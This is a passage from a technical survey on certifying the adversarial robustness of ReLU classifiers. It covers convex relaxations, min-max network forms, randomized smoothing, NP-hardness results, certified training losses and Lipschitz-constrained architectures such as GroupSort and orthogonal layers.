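Interval analysis fails on convex functions because they can have the same value at two inputs, as |x| does at −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation succeeds because a convex piecewise-linear function can be written as a linear function plus ReLUs with positive weights. The relaxation encloses each ReLU in the smallest convex shape, and for convex functions of one variable, adding these shapes gives the smallest convex shape around the sum of the ReLUs.

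Each bend in the function can come from a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, and the triangle relaxation is exact for every combination. A function with ten bends has 1,024 such networks, and DeepPoly with a lower line of zero is exact on only one of them. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations might therefore produce better networks, if the optimisation problems those relaxations cause can be overcome.

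The "open" entries don't matter for classifiers on a line, because we can choose the score. We again use the sum of steep steps, with each step centred on a boundary point. Between two neighbouring boundary points, only the nearest steps vary, and the score is 1 minus two ReLU terms (or the negative of this). The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum of such a score, so it certifies every box strictly between the two points. The triangle relaxation is therefore complete on piecewise-linear functions of one variable, and one implementation works for all radii.

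With two variables, the trouble starts at max(x, y). To prove that no ReLU network gives exact triangle bounds for it, Baader and colleagues zoom in on a point of the line x = y, so closely that each ReLU in the network either never switches or switches exactly on that line. They show that the triangle bounds there are no tighter than those for a network with a single ReLU,

b + w₁x + w₂y + α · max(0, x − y).

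The only network of this form that equals the maximum is y + max(0, x − y), and the triangle relaxation gives it too high an upper bound on the unit square, as shown earlier. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, so all other relaxations of this kind fail too.

For the corner classifier, this looseness affects only class 2. The triangle relaxation gives exact lower bounds on the network y + max(0, x − y), so it certifies every robust input in class 1. In class 2, it certifies the point (−1, −1) only for radii below 1/2, although the true radius is 1. Interval analysis of the same network certifies that point only for radii below 1/3.

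Other implementations do better. Triangle bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds on the same network, so the triangle relaxation also satisfies the tolerant definition. But the theorem about max(x, y) doesn't settle whether any ReLU implementation of this corner gets the full radius.

### Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly

A joint relaxation encloses the combined graph of several neurons in one convex shape. This solves the problem with max(x, y). Mao and colleagues show that it is enough to relate the single ReLU in y + max(0, x − y) to both x and y. On the unit square this gives the extra constraint max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output is at most 1.

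More generally, a relaxation that uses the smallest convex shape around a whole layer is exact on every network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a linear function of its inputs and hidden neurons, and a linear function has the same maximum and minimum over a set as over the smallest convex shape containing it. However, Sälzer and Lange's hardness result applies even to networks with one hidden layer, so no program can compute with these shapes quickly in every case unless P = NP.

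With more layers, even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is incomplete. Mao and colleagues give an example on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network outputs |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The output would be 0 at u = (1, 1), but no input produces that pair. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is zero. So the output is never below 1.

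But the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give u = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2), and (1, 1) is halfway between them, so any convex shape that contains all the reachable pairs also contains (1, 1). The relaxation of the later layers starts from this shape, so its lower bound is at most 0. If we subtract 0.5 from the output to get a classifier's score, the whole square belongs to class 1 with a margin of at least 0.5, but the relaxation cannot certify this.

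A relaxation that covers all of a network's layers at once is exact. But for any fixed fraction below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which a relaxation covering that fraction of the layers at a time fails. They separate the two halves of a network like the one above with layers that copy their input unchanged. With enough of these, no group of layers that the relaxation treats together contains parts of both halves. They can also make the error as large as they like by scaling up the weights.

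Mao and colleagues' clipping construction, described earlier, restores exactness on a given region. If the output's true range there is from m to n, the new output is

m + max(0, y − m) − max(0, y − n),

where y is the old output. This takes two extra ReLUs per output, so the network barely grows.

In the example, the true range is 1 to 2, so m = 1 and n = 2. The first ReLU exceeds the second by between 0 and 1 for every value of y. This is a linear constraint on the pair, so the joint relaxation preserves it and returns exactly 1 to 2, even though its bounds on y are still loose. A relaxation that handles the two ReLUs separately can lose the constraint.

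This doesn't make joint relaxations complete in Leino's sense, because each clip works for only one region and Leino requires a single implementation for all robust inputs. The one-hidden-layer network y + max(0, x − y) meets that requirement for the corner classifier in the maximum norm, but the rewriting theorem gives no such implementation for boundaries that need deeper networks.

Joint relaxations can also speed up exact search. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound may need 2^(d−1) cases (512 for ten inputs) with a separate relaxation for each neuron, but needs only one with the joint relaxation.

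### Networks written as minima of maxima

Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, change the representation of the network instead of tightening the relaxation. They use the fact that every ReLU network with one output can take the form

g(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢⱼ · x + bᵢⱼ),

with finitely many linear functions. To certify class 1, we have to show that g stays non-negative over the whole set of allowed inputs. For each i, the maximum over j is a convex function, and standard solvers can minimise a convex function over a ball. The smallest of these minima is the true minimum of g, so the certificate is exact.

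Anderson and colleagues combine these problems into a single convex program. They first let the attacker choose a probability distribution over inputs instead of a single input. This gives the attacker no advantage, because an average score cannot be lower than the lowest score. They then prove that an optimal distribution needs at most one input for each i. The solution also identifies a worst-case input.

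The method requires a convex, bounded set of allowed inputs and a mild condition on the dual problem, that some point strictly satisfies all its nonlinear constraints. One version also requires every linear function in the list to equal the maximum somewhere, and linear programs can find and remove those that never do.

This certifier is exact at Euclidean corners. The corner score max(x₁, x₂) is already in the required form, with a single i. At the input (3, 4) and radius 4.5, the score's minimum over the disc is about 0.36, so the method certifies an input that the Lipschitz check rejects. Because the solver works with the disc itself, the edge of the certified region follows the quarter circle. Leino's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because this edge is curved.

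The guarantee covers only one class. Certifying class 2 requires maximising g, and maximising convex functions is hard in general. The function −g is also piecewise linear, so it has its own min-max form, and storing both forms would cover both classes. This is easy for the corner, since −max(x₁, x₂) = min(−x₁, −x₂). In general, though, the second form may be much larger than the first.

The main unanswered question is how many linear functions the min-max form of a ReLU network needs. The theorem that every ReLU network has such a form doesn't give this number. The earlier hardness argument implies that, for some networks, the conversion must be slow or its result very large, unless P = NP. Anderson and colleagues leave to future work both more efficient conversions and a comparison of the number of linear regions in the two kinds of model.

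Their experiments avoid conversion by training min-max models directly. On MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8, they trained a model with 15 × 15 linear functions and certified only the 3s. Each check took 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 3.67 seconds for α,β-CROWN on a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons and similar plain accuracy. The min-max model also had larger certified radii. The experiment compared two separately trained models on an easy task, so it doesn't show that the approach would work for a large existing network.

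### Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier

Suppose that the majority vote in randomized smoothing is between two classes, that the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, and that the winning class has a share p of the vote. The vote's outcome cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius is valid for every classifier with the same vote share. It may still be far smaller than the true radius of a particular smoothed classifier.

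The earlier example on a line shows the difference. Let the original classifier predict class 1 between −1 and 1, and let σ = 1. At x = 0, class 1 gets 68.3% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.475. The vote changes at about 0.93 on either side, so the true radius is nearly twice as large.

The certificate cannot rule out a different original classifier that predicts class 1 for every x below 0.475. With that classifier, class 1 would also get 68.3% of the vote at x = 0, and the winning class would change at exactly x = 0.475. A method would need more information than the vote share at x = 0 to certify a larger radius.

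Smoothing has also moved the decision boundary from 1 to about 0.93. With σ = 2, class 1 gets 38.3% of the vote at x = 0, where its share is highest, so the smoothed classifier never predicts class 1. The smoothed classifier is therefore not an implementation of the original in Leino's sense.

Smoothing is exact for its own classifier at every radius only when the smoothed boundary is flat. Let p(x) now be the vote share of class 1 at x. The score σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and its absolute value is the certified radius. Smoothing is therefore a Lipschitz check on this score, and it is exact at every radius only if the score equals the signed distance to the smoothed boundary. The two are equal when the boundary is flat. Any other boundary has inputs with two or more nearest boundary points, where the distance has a kink, but Gaussian averaging makes the score smooth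 everywhere, so the score cannot equal the distance.

Smoothing also limits which decision boundaries are possible, and no smoothed classifier can have exactly the corner classifier's boundary. If a Gaussian-averaged vote is tied along part of a straight line, it is tied along the whole line. The corner classifier's boundary includes the negative half of each axis, so a smoothed classifier with that boundary would also have ties along the positive halves, where class 1 should win.

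## How can a certifiable implementation be found?

No fast method is likely to find a certifiable implementation of every decision boundary, because such a method would also decide robustness quickly. Developers instead include the certifier's check in the training loss, so that training chooses the boundary and the implementation together. This can produce networks that are easy to certify, but the loss measures certification only on the training inputs. Training with a more precise certifier can also give worse results.

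### Converting a network is as hard as certifying it

Unless P = NP, no fast procedure can convert every ReLU network into one that makes the same predictions and whose robustness a fast certifier can check exactly. As noted earlier, running the certifier on the converted network would decide whether the original is robust.

The tolerant version of Leino's definition, which requires certificates only for inputs that are robust at radius (1 + γ)ε, doesn't make conversion easier. We can show this with a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, similar to one that Wang and colleagues use. The network has one input xᵢ per variable. Let s(z) be 0 for z ≤ 0.6, 1 for z ≥ 0.7, and linear in between. A variable contributes s(xᵢ) to each clause that contains it, and its negation contributes s(1 − xᵢ). The value of a clause is the sum of its three contributions, and the network's score is the smallest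 clause value minus 1/2.

If the formula has a solution, setting each xᵢ to 1 where the solution makes it true and 0 where it makes it false gives every clause a value of at least 1, so the score is positive. If the formula has no solution, the score is −1/2 at every input. Any input can be turned into an assignment by reading xᵢ as true if it is at least 0.6 and as false otherwise. Some clause fails under this assignment, and all three of its contributions are 0.

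Suppose we certify the input where every xᵢ is 1/2, which has a negative score, at maximum-norm radius ε = 0.6. If the formula has a solution, an input with a positive score lies 0.5 away, so a sound certifier must answer 0. If it has no solution, every input gets the same prediction, so even a tolerant certifier must answer 1. A fast conversion for the tolerant version would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, however large γ is. The same argument works in the Euclidean norm with a larger radius.

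The Lipschitz check and interval analysis both satisfy the tolerant definition, so certifiable implementations exist. Unless P = NP, these implementations must be slow to find or very large for some networks.

### Approximating a network's range

Wang and colleagues proved a related hardness result about approximate bounds. For a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, estimating the lowest and highest outputs with error at most δ is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both is always close enough.

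The 3-SAT network shows that even a rough estimate of a network's highest output can be as hard to compute as solving 3-SAT. If we leave out the −1/2 and cap the score at 1, the highest output is 1 when the formula has a solution and 0 when it doesn't, so an estimate with an error of 0.49 is enough to tell whether a solution exists. Wang and colleagues also show that the problem is not much harder than 3-SAT, provided the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision. They conclude that it is strictly harder than NP-complete problems if coNP is not contained in NP, which most computer scientists believe is the case.

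The interval approximation theorems show that there are networks whose interval bounds are close to a target function's true range on every box. The hardness of the range problem limits how quickly anyone can build such a network, because running interval analysis on it once, with the whole input space as the box, would solve that problem. Already having an ordinary network that computes the target function doesn't help, because the hard cases in the proof are themselves networks.

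The abstract of the paper draws a broader conclusion, that constructing a provably robust network is hard even from a robust one. This is true if the new network has to match the old one's range on every box, but not if it only has to certify a finite list of inputs. For each listed point p of class 1, define

b_p(x) = max(0, 1 − k · Σᵢ [max(0, xᵢ − pᵢ − ε) + max(0, pᵢ − xᵢ − ε)]).

A certifiable network for a finite list of labeled points can use one function for each point p of class 1. The function is 1 within maximum-norm distance ε of p and falls to 0 outside. Adding up these functions and subtracting 1/2 gives a score that is positive for class 1 and negative for class 2. If points with different labels are more than 2ε apart and the functions fall steeply enough, interval analysis certifies every listed point. The network needs 2d + 1 ReLUs per point of class 1, where d is the number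 of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, that is 6,145 ReLUs per point. But the network only memorizes the listed points, and it assigns class 2 to almost every new image.

### Checking that two networks agree

Even if someone offers a certifiable network f′ as a replacement for f, checking that the two have the same decision boundary is hard. The formula has no solution if and only if the 3-SAT network makes the same predictions as a network that always outputs −1/2. A fast test for equal predictions would therefore solve 3-SAT. One input on which f and f′ make different predictions is enough to reject f′, but a search that finds no such input doesn't prove that their predictions always match.

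A certificate for f′ applies to f only if the two make the same predictions around the input. A developer who cannot prove this can still use f′ as the classifier, in which case f′ must classify well but need not match f.

Training takes this approach from the start. It doesn't have to preserve a given boundary, so it can avoid boundaries that are hard to certify. The hardness results above therefore leave open whether it will succeed on a particular dataset. Leino and colleagues warn that the networks in their 2021 existence theorem may not be easy to find by training.

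### GloRo training

Leino and colleagues introduced GloRo Nets, short for globally robust networks, which add a "not certified" class to an ordinary classifier. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i, and let j be the class with the highest score at x. The score of the extra class is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

If all the constants are equal, this is the runner-up's score plus the most that a perturbation of size ε could reduce its gap to the winner. If fⱼ is still higher, no such perturbation can change the prediction.

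Training then uses the standard cross-entropy loss for classification, with the extra class included but never the correct answer. If t is the correct class, the loss is

−log [exp(f_t) / (exp(f_⊥) + Σᵢ exp(fᵢ))].

Suppose the correct class has a score of 3, the only other class has a score of 1, and ε = 0.5. Without the extra class, the loss is 0.13. If both Lipschitz constants are 1, the extra class scores 2 and the loss is 0.41. If both are 3, it scores 4, so the network does not certify its prediction and the loss rises to 1.35. Training can reduce the loss by widening the gap between the scores or by lowering the Lipschitz constants. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor cannot make an uncertified prediction certifiable, because the constants grow by the same factor.

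The loss can therefore change an implementation without moving its boundary. The kinked function from the one-dimensional example has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 10 beyond it. At x = 1, the margin is 1, but for ε = 0.5 the check requires a margin of 5. Reducing the steeper slope to 1 lowers the required margin to 0.5 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Training on an example at x = 1 tends to flatten the function at all larger x, even where there is no data, because one constant covers the whole input space. Leino and colleagues expect this to bring the global constant closer to the local ones.

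Using one constant also saves memory, because GloRo training computes one set of constants for the whole training batch, while a method based on local constants needs a separate bound for every input.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two terms. The first is cross-entropy on the original scores, which rewards correct predictions. The second, weighted by λ, measures how much the extra class changes the network's output probabilities, and so rewards certifiable predictions. Developers can use λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for certification.

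Neither loss requires the score to equal the distance to the boundary. Both use a single radius and evaluate the network only on the training data, so a network can have a low loss and still leave much of its robust region uncertified.

### The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss

Another loss rewards distance from the boundary more directly. It applies to two-class networks whose architecture keeps their Lipschitz constant at or below 1. For an input x with label y, which is 1 or −1, the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (hKR) loss is

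−y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)),

where m is a chosen margin and α is a weight. The first term rewards a score that is as far as possible from zero on the correct side. Since the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it can get far from zero only by rising steadily away from the boundary. The second term penalises scores that are on the wrong side or within m of zero.

Minimising the first term alone can produce a bad classifier. Suppose 20 data points lie at 0, 1, 2, …, 19, with labels alternating from −1 at 0 to 1 at 19, and the two end points occur slightly more often than the others. The functions with Lipschitz constant 1 that minimise the first term have the form x − T between the first point and the last. For any T, at least nine of the 20 points get the wrong label. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error in such cases can be arbitrarily close to 50%, even though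 the classes don't overlap.

The second term fixes this. If m = 0.5 and α is large, the score must be at least 0.5 on the correct side at every point. Only a zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 achieves this, and between the end points it equals the signed distance to the boundary.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (Coiffier and Béthune, 2024) states a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that the training inputs cover the whole domain except a shell of inputs within m of the boundary. According to the theorem, any function that minimises the first term among functions with Lipschitz constant 1 and a second term of zero equals the signed distance outside the shell and differs from it by at most 2m inside the shell.

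The exact equality fails at corners. The proof takes the learned function to be zero on the original boundary, but the assumptions fix its sign only outside the shell. For the corner classifier max(x₁, x₂), replacing the sharp corner with an arc of radius m in the learned boundary lowers the loss. With m = 0.1, the learned score at (1, 1) is about 1.456, while the distance to the original boundary is 1.414. The excess is at most about 0.41m, so it vanishes as m goes to zero. The learned score is still the exact distance to the learned boundary, so the Lipschitz check is exact for the learned classifier.

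The best function also depends on the weight α. In the example with 20 points, it remains x − T if α is sufficiently small. The earlier theorem of Béthune and colleagues on one-class classification allows any positive weight, but its proof assumes that the second term is zero. Coiffier and Béthune used α = 100 and m = 0.01 in most of their experiments. A smaller m allows a closer match to the signed distance, but they report that it requires many more parameters and makes training less stable.

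For networks with Lipschitz constant 1, cross-entropy can also trade accuracy for larger certified radii. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a number τ before computing the loss. A small τ makes the loss behave like the first hKR term and favours large certified radii, while a large τ favours accuracy. They argue that these networks are thought to be inaccurate partly because τ is usually left at 1.

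### Why the data leave the implementation open

Coiffier and Béthune applied the hKR loss to shapes in two and three dimensions, where 10,000 to 1 million sampled points can cover the space reasonably well. They only needed to know whether each point was inside or outside the shape. No image dataset covers a 3,072-dimensional space this well, and the loss does little to constrain the score between distant training inputs.

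In the earlier example, with a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative point at (−1, 0), the Lipschitz check at ε = 1 accepts the whole robust region when the score is the signed distance, x₁, but only two rays when the score is half the difference between the distances to the negative and positive points. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1 and equal 1 at the positive point and −1 at the negative point. They therefore have the same hKR loss for every α and m, so training on these two points does not favor the better implementation.

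### Unit-gradient methods

One way to distinguish the two scores is to look at their slopes away from the data. The slope of x₁ is 1 everywhere, whereas at (0, 1) the other score's slope is only about 0.71. The eikonal loss penalises this difference:

∫ (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)² dx.

The eikonal loss is zero when the score has slope 1 almost everywhere. It needs no labels, so a program can evaluate it at any input, but it must be combined with a loss that puts the boundary in the right place. Even when the eikonal loss is zero, the score may not be the signed distance, as the earlier example on a line showed.

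In computer graphics, the loss is often the squared difference between the score and the true signed distance at sampled points. This suits shapes whose boundaries are known. For a neural classifier, the true distance at an input is its robust radius, which is hard to compute. The hKR loss doesn't require computing this radius because it needs only labels.

A small eikonal loss also does not prove that the slope never exceeds 1. Coiffier and Béthune found that networks trained with this loss still had steeper slopes in some places, even after long training. In one test, they compared several networks' scores with the true distance at 100,000 random points, and only the network with a built-in limit on its Lipschitz constant never overestimated the distance. If a program uses the score as a guaranteed radius, an overestimate makes the certificate unsound. The eikonal loss can improve an implementation,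 but the certifier still needs a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant.

### Certifiability has to generalise too

A new input counts towards verified robust accuracy only if the classifier predicts the right class, the decision boundary is far enough away, and the certifier can prove from the score that it is. Ordinary training optimizes only for the first condition. The third can fail even when the first two hold, because training rounds the score's level curves only near the training inputs.

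A global Lipschitz constant K extends the guarantee at a training input to nearby inputs. If the check guarantees a radius r at a training input, it guarantees at least r − t at every input within distance t < r of it, because the margin can fall by at most Kt. For image classifiers, this covers few new inputs, because two different photographs usually differ by far more than the certified radius.

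Leino notes that verified robust accuracy generalises worse than plain accuracy would suggest. This fits the concern about certifiability but doesn't confirm it, because the uncertified test inputs may be closer to the decision boundary than the training inputs were. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how many of those test inputs are actually robust, which an exact verifier could determine.

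### Small networks give up accuracy for certificates

In Leino's experiment with 2, 20 and 200 neurons, the two smaller networks learned a blunter corner, which is easier to certify. The form of the loss helps to explain this. The basic GloRo loss treats a correct prediction without a certificate as an error, just like a wrong prediction. A network that cannot round its level curves may therefore do better by moving the boundary, even if this costs some correct predictions. (Leino used the loss with two terms and λ = 1.2, which weights the two goals separately but still allows such a trade.)

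This trade-off makes it hard to measure how much an incomplete certifier harms a trained network. Counting the robust inputs without certificates misses any accuracy lost during training to keep that count low. Leino also observes that the certified accuracy of these networks is lower than their accuracy under attack, so some robust inputs may still lack certificates.

### The paradox of certified training

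In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and found that tighter relaxations produced networks with fewer certificates, although one might expect more. They measured tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified inputs against radius. The last column gives the share of inputs certified after training, at a maximum-norm radius of 0.3.

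| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox tracks linear layers exactly but uses interval bounds for any ReLU that could be on or off. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the inner layers and DeepPoly's method for the final bound. DeepZ encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines.

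hBox is always at least as tight as interval analysis, so it gives every certificate that interval analysis gives on a network. The best network for hBox must therefore have at least as many certificates as the best network for interval analysis. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any pair of relaxations where one is strictly tighter. The expressive power of the relaxations cannot explain why training with hBox did worse, so the optimiser must have failed to find the better networks.

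"On the Paradox of Certified Training" identifies two properties that make tight relaxations hard to optimise. Some produce a loss that jumps when a weight changes slightly, and some produce a loss that is very sensitive to the weights. Interval analysis has neither problem. The paper also reports attempts to modify the relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the jump with a network that has one weight w and computes max(0, x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. If w is between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on whether the ReLU's input range extends further above or below zero. When w is at or below 0, it uses the flat line and gets the exact lower bound, 1, but when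 w is between 0 and 1, it uses the sloping line and gets w. The bound therefore falls from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0. Interval analysis gives 1 in both cases.

Suppose the optimiser starts from w = 0.5 and follows the gradient to reduce DeepPoly's bound. It lowers w, and the bound falls towards 0. But if a step takes w below 0, the bound jumps to 1 and its gradient there is zero, so the gradient doesn't move w back up.

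Balauca and colleagues smooth out such jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, and they prove that the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable under mild conditions. Randomized smoothing instead adds noise to the inputs, and it changes the classifier. In the example, if the changes to w have standard deviation 0.1, the averaged bound at w = 0 is about 0.54 and varies smoothly on both sides. The amount of noise needs tuning, because too little leaves the bad local minima in place and too much flattens the loss until the useful minima also disappear.

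Two ways of estimating the averaged loss were tested. One uses only loss values, and the other uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives the certified accuracy after training.

| Relaxation | Ordinary training | Smoothed, without gradients | Smoothed, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

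With either form of smoothing, tighter relaxations did better, which supports the view that optimisation causes the paradox. However, the best smoothed result was only 0.65 percentage points above ordinary interval training.

Interval bounds still gave the best results in 2026, ahead of smoothing. According to Balauca and colleagues, the leading methods tighten these bounds during training by deliberately making them unsound. A separate, sound verifier must then certify the trained network.

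## What must the architecture provide?

Training can find a certifiable implementation only if the architecture can express one and has enough parameters to compute it. The Lipschitz check also requires a proven value for K, so a program must be able to calculate a tight bound from the weights with little compute. This bound is loose for ordinary ReLU layers. Layers that sort pairs of neurons can make it tight, but they are piecewise linear, so near a corner they can only approximate the rounded level curves that an exact certificate requires.

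### Why multiplying the layers' norms overestimates

The usual bound on K, which we call the layerwise bound, is the product of the norms of a network's weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so the layerwise bound is always valid. It is too large when the layers cannot all stretch the same change by their full factors.

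Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, illustrate this with |x|, computed as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches a change in x by √2 in Euclidean length. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs, turning a change of (1, 1), which has length √2, into a change of 2, so its norm is also √2. The layerwise bound is √2 · √2 = 2, but |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. The second layer would stretch a change by √2 only if both ReLU outputs changed by the same amount, which can't happen because at least one of them is always zero.

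Using K = 2 for the score |x| − 1 halves every certified radius, because the score's smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. For example, the point x = 3 has a margin of 2 and is 2 away from the nearest boundary point, x = 1, but the check guarantees a radius of only 2/2 = 1. The other boundary point is x = −1.

In the maximum norm, no other choice of weights helps. Huster and colleagues prove that any ReLU network computing a function of one variable has a layerwise bound of at least S/2, where S is the sum of all absolute changes in the function's slope and its absolute slopes at the two ends. For |x|, S = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the bound is at least 2. The previous section's zigzag through 20 alternately labelled points changes slope by 2 at 18 points, so S = 38 and the bound is at least 19. The zigzag's true constant is 1, so the check guarantees at most 1/19 of the true distance.

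A tighter method bounds two layers together by taking the steepest linear function over every on/off pattern of the ReLUs between them. For |x| this gives the exact value, 1. But the method also counts patterns that never occur. For example, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1) never has a slope above 1, but the method gives 2, the slope it would have if both ReLUs were on together. The number of patterns also doubles with each ReLU, so on larger networks a program can only compute an upper bound on the maximum.

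### ReLUs shorten the gradient

The gradient of a score is the vector of its rates of change, and its length is the slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, trace the looseness to layers that shorten this gradient as it is computed backwards from the output to the input. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so the score can have slope 1 only if no layer shortens it. A ReLU that is off shortens it by setting one entry to zero.

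Dividing both layers of the |x| network by √2 reduces each layer's norm to 1. At x = 2, the gradient starts at the output as (0.71, 0.71), with length 1. The second ReLU is off, so the gradient becomes (0.71, 0), and passing it back through the first layer gives 0.5. The network now has a layerwise bound of 1, but it computes |x|/2, so the certificates are no larger than before.

Anil and colleagues prove a general version for the Euclidean norm. Suppose every weight matrix has norm at most 1, and the activation acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. Then a score with slope 1 almost everywhere must be linear. As shown earlier, a two-class score that is exact at every radius is a multiple of the signed distance, which has slope 1 almost everywhere. An ordinary ReLU network certified with the layerwise bound can therefore be exact at every radius only if its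 decision boundary is flat.

The theorem rules out computing |x| exactly, but a very deep network can approximate it closely. Suppose the network stores x as the point (x, 0) in the plane. One layer of ReLUs between two rotations can project every point on one side of a line onto that line and leave the other side unchanged, with a large bias keeping the second neuron active. If each of L such layers turns the line by a further 180°/L, the negative half of the axis rotates onto the positive half, which stays fixed. Every weight matrix has norm 1, and each layer multiplies the length of the rotating half by cos(180°/L). The network therefore computes x for positive inputs and c · |x| for negative ones, where c is 0.61 with 10 layers and 0.95 with 100.

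Depth does not help in the maximum norm. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) note in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* that ReLU networks with a layerwise bound of 1 in that norm cannot approximate |x| arbitrarily well, even between −1 and 1.

### Sorting neurons and keeping the weights orthogonal

MinMax activations avoid this loss, and so does GroupSort, which sorts groups of any size. Sorting only reorders the gradient's entries, so the gradient's norm stays the same. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs (x, −x)/√2, and sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the layerwise bound is exact.

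The weights must preserve the gradient too. A matrix with norm 1 may still shrink some directions, because the norm is only the largest of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network has slope 1 almost everywhere and its weight matrices have Euclidean norms of at most 1, we can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. Restricting the search to these matrices, which we will call orthogonal, therefore excludes none of these functions.

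Anil and colleagues enforce orthogonality by repeatedly replacing each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Values that start between 0 and 1 never rise above 1, so stopping early loses some slope but keeps the bound sound, apart from rounding errors. They run two or three rounds at each training step and 15 or more at the end.

Orthogonality is harder to impose on convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. (This assumes that the image wraps around at the edges and is much larger than the filter.) Their architecture therefore has no convolutions, and instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

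### Which architectures can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function?

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This requirement excludes no decision boundary, because we can always rescale the scores, but it does exclude some implementations. The question is whether the remaining ones include scores close to the signed distance.

In *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, Eckstein (2020) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain while being 1-Lipschitz themselves. Eckstein makes the target slightly less steep to leave room for small errors in the network's slopes, then smooths it and finds a network that approximates both its values and its slopes.

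This theorem is about the true Lipschitz constant, and the layerwise bound of such a network may be much larger. Computing the true constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so a certifier may have no practical way to confirm that the network is 1-Lipschitz. The certifier therefore needs a family of networks for which a Lipschitz bound of 1 can be proved from the weights.

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks form such a family when the maximum norm limits each layer. Their proof requires that for any two functions f and g in the family, their pointwise maximum and minimum are also in it. A network can produce both by computing f and g side by side and sorting the outputs. In the maximum norm, the pair (f, g) changes no faster than the faster of the two, so the network stays within the limit. In the Euclidean norm, the pair can change √2 times as fast, which would break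 the limit. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to layers with Euclidean norm at most 1, as Brau and colleagues also note.

But a certificate against Euclidean perturbations doesn't need Euclidean norms between hidden layers. Tanielian and colleagues require each row of the first weight matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute entries of each row in later matrices to add up to at most 1. After the first layer, the maximum-norm distance between the hidden values of two inputs is then at most the Euclidean distance between the inputs, and no later layer increases it.

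MinMax networks with these limits can also preserve a piecewise-linear boundary, because they represent every piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly. These results are for a single score, which is enough for two classes. With more classes, using one such network per class guarantees only that each score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, which can halve the certified radius.

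### Residual networks

A residual layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τ · Wᵀ max(0, Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖²,

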